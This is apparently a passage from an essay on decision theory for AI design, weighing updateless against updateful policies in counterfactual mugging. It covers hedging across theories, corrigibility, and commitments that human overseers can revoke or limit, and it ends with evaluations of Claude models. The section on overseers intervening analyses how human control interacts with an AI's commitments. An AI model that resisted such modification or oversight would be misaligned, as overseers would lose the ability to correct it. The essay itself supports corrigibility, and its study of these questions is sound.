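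MacAskill and colleagues consider a related objection, that their scale is biased towards evidential theory. They compare it with putting average and total utilitarianism on one scale by matching them in a world of one person. In a world of *n* people, giving everyone one more unit of welfare is then *n* times more valuable on the total view, so the total view nearly always wins. They answer that their scale sometimes favours causal theory. In their example, the agent will give its winnings to charity, but an evil twin faces the same choice with half the money and will give to a cause that undoes the good. The stakes are $10,000 under causal theory and only about $5,000 under evidential theory. Similarly, the second scale does not always favour updateless theory in the mugger's case. With a reward of $150, the updateless gain on that scale is $50 against a loss of $100, so *k* has to exceed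 two thirds for paying to be the better choice.

A shared value function is plausible when two theories disagree about which probabilities to use, but it may not be available here. If *L* measures how much someone cares about an unrealized branch, updateful and updateless people value the same course of events differently. Their dispute is then more like the one between average and total utilitarians, and it is unclear what *k* would measure. A person might be unsure what they care about, but two designers who were both sure and cared about different things would need a compromise. No evidence about decision theory could provide that compromise, and the $5 book wouldn't show which designer was right.

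The main argument of *The Evidentialist's Wager* doesn't transfer to designers without changes, either. The paper argues that an altruist should usually follow evidential theory, even if they think causal theory is likelier to be right, because the universe probably contains many agents similar enough to them that their choice is evidence about the others' choices. Evidential theory counts all these agents, while causal theory counts only what the altruist brings about. MacAskill and colleagues extend this argument to functional decision theory. But a designer who sets the rule for 1,000 copies of an AI causes all of their choices. If every copy faces its own mugger, the gain and the loss are both multiplied by 1,000, so the threshold for *k* stays the same.

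Hedging also requires a theory of how to hedge, and people can be uncertain about that theory too, which leads to a regress. One rival rule, My Favourite Theory, is to follow whichever theory seems most likely to be right. Under this rule, the AI would pay only if *k* exceeded 0.5. MacAskill and colleagues assume that the regress has some solution and leave open whether people ought to hedge at all.

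Despite these problems, the calculation helps to explain why paying the mugger can seem attractive. MacAskill points out that, given his own attitude to money, 2% confidence in evidential theory is enough to justify taking one box in the usual Newcomb's problem, so the intuition in favor of taking one box is weak evidence for the theory. With Nesov's reward of $10,000, 2% confidence in updatelessness is enough to justify paying on either of the first two scales. So someone who is inclined to pay may still think the updateful theory is almost certainly right.

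### Commitments that can be changed or limited

Designers could also make the AI updateless but keep the power to change it. This requires the AI to accept being changed, which is called corrigibility. Demski and colleagues describe a corrigible AI as one that doesn't want to encourage, prevent or otherwise manipulate a human who comes to modify it. They hope to eventually apply their work on self-trust to this problem by treating corrigibility as a question of whether the AI trusts humans. They say their theorems are still far from giving significant practical advice.

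A commitment that people can revoke is worth less from the start. If there is a 20% chance that they will cancel it before the AI pays, and the predictor foresees exactly when they will, the policy is worth 0.8 × $450 = $360. The timing of their checks matters more than the percentage, because overseers who check on the AI after it has been asked to pay will see that it is about to lose $100 for nothing. If they always step in, the predictor will expect this and the policy will be worth nothing. An updateless AI with updateful overseers therefore behaves like an updateful one.

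The designers could fix this by applying changes only to coins that nobody has tossed yet, much as new laws usually don't apply to past conduct. Every toss made under the old rule would keep its full $450, and the designers could still replace a bad prior for later tosses. They would also need an expiry date, because otherwise a mugger who came back every week about the same old coin could keep collecting $5,200 a year, however often they changed the rule.

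Another option is to commit the AI only in specified cases. For example, it might pay only predictors with an independently checked record, only on physical coins tossed after the commitment, and only up to $1,000 in total. A mistake about updatelessness could then cost at most $1,000 in these cases. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* objects to such approaches because dispositions and plans formed in advance don't cover situations that nobody anticipated. This is a real drawback, but those are also the situations where the designers have the least idea whether they would approve of paying. Open-minded rules, which let an agent revise its policy as it thinks of new possibilities, could later extend the list of cases.

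A short list with a spending limit and no retroactive changes seems the safest of these options for an AI that its developers can still modify. It partly follows Christiano's advice that designers lean towards updatelessness, without requiring them to decide now how far to go. It is a poor choice if the AI will mostly deal with agents that commit early. If Ann's opponent in Chicken knows that her commitment doesn't cover their encounter, the opponent can commit first and make her swerve.

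### What developers have published

Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 addressed a related question, the choice between causal and evidential decision theory. In the comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz's review of the model's system card (the report Anthropic published with the model), a member of the team that built the test says that it contains only a few cases, such as counterfactual mugging, where updateful evidential theory and updateless theories give different answers. Leaving aside questions that also tested unrelated attitudes, the team found 17 on which the model didn't fully give the evidential answer in repeated runs. Only two of them were cases where the updateful and updateless answers differ.

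Those results provide very little evidence of how updateless the model is, and none of how updateless Anthropic wants it to be. The table of contents of Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists no section on decision theory. Tentative plans for the test include adding questions that measure updatelessness separately. With those, a developer could at least find out whether training had already given a model a tendency to pay or to refuse, and whether that tendency changed between versions.
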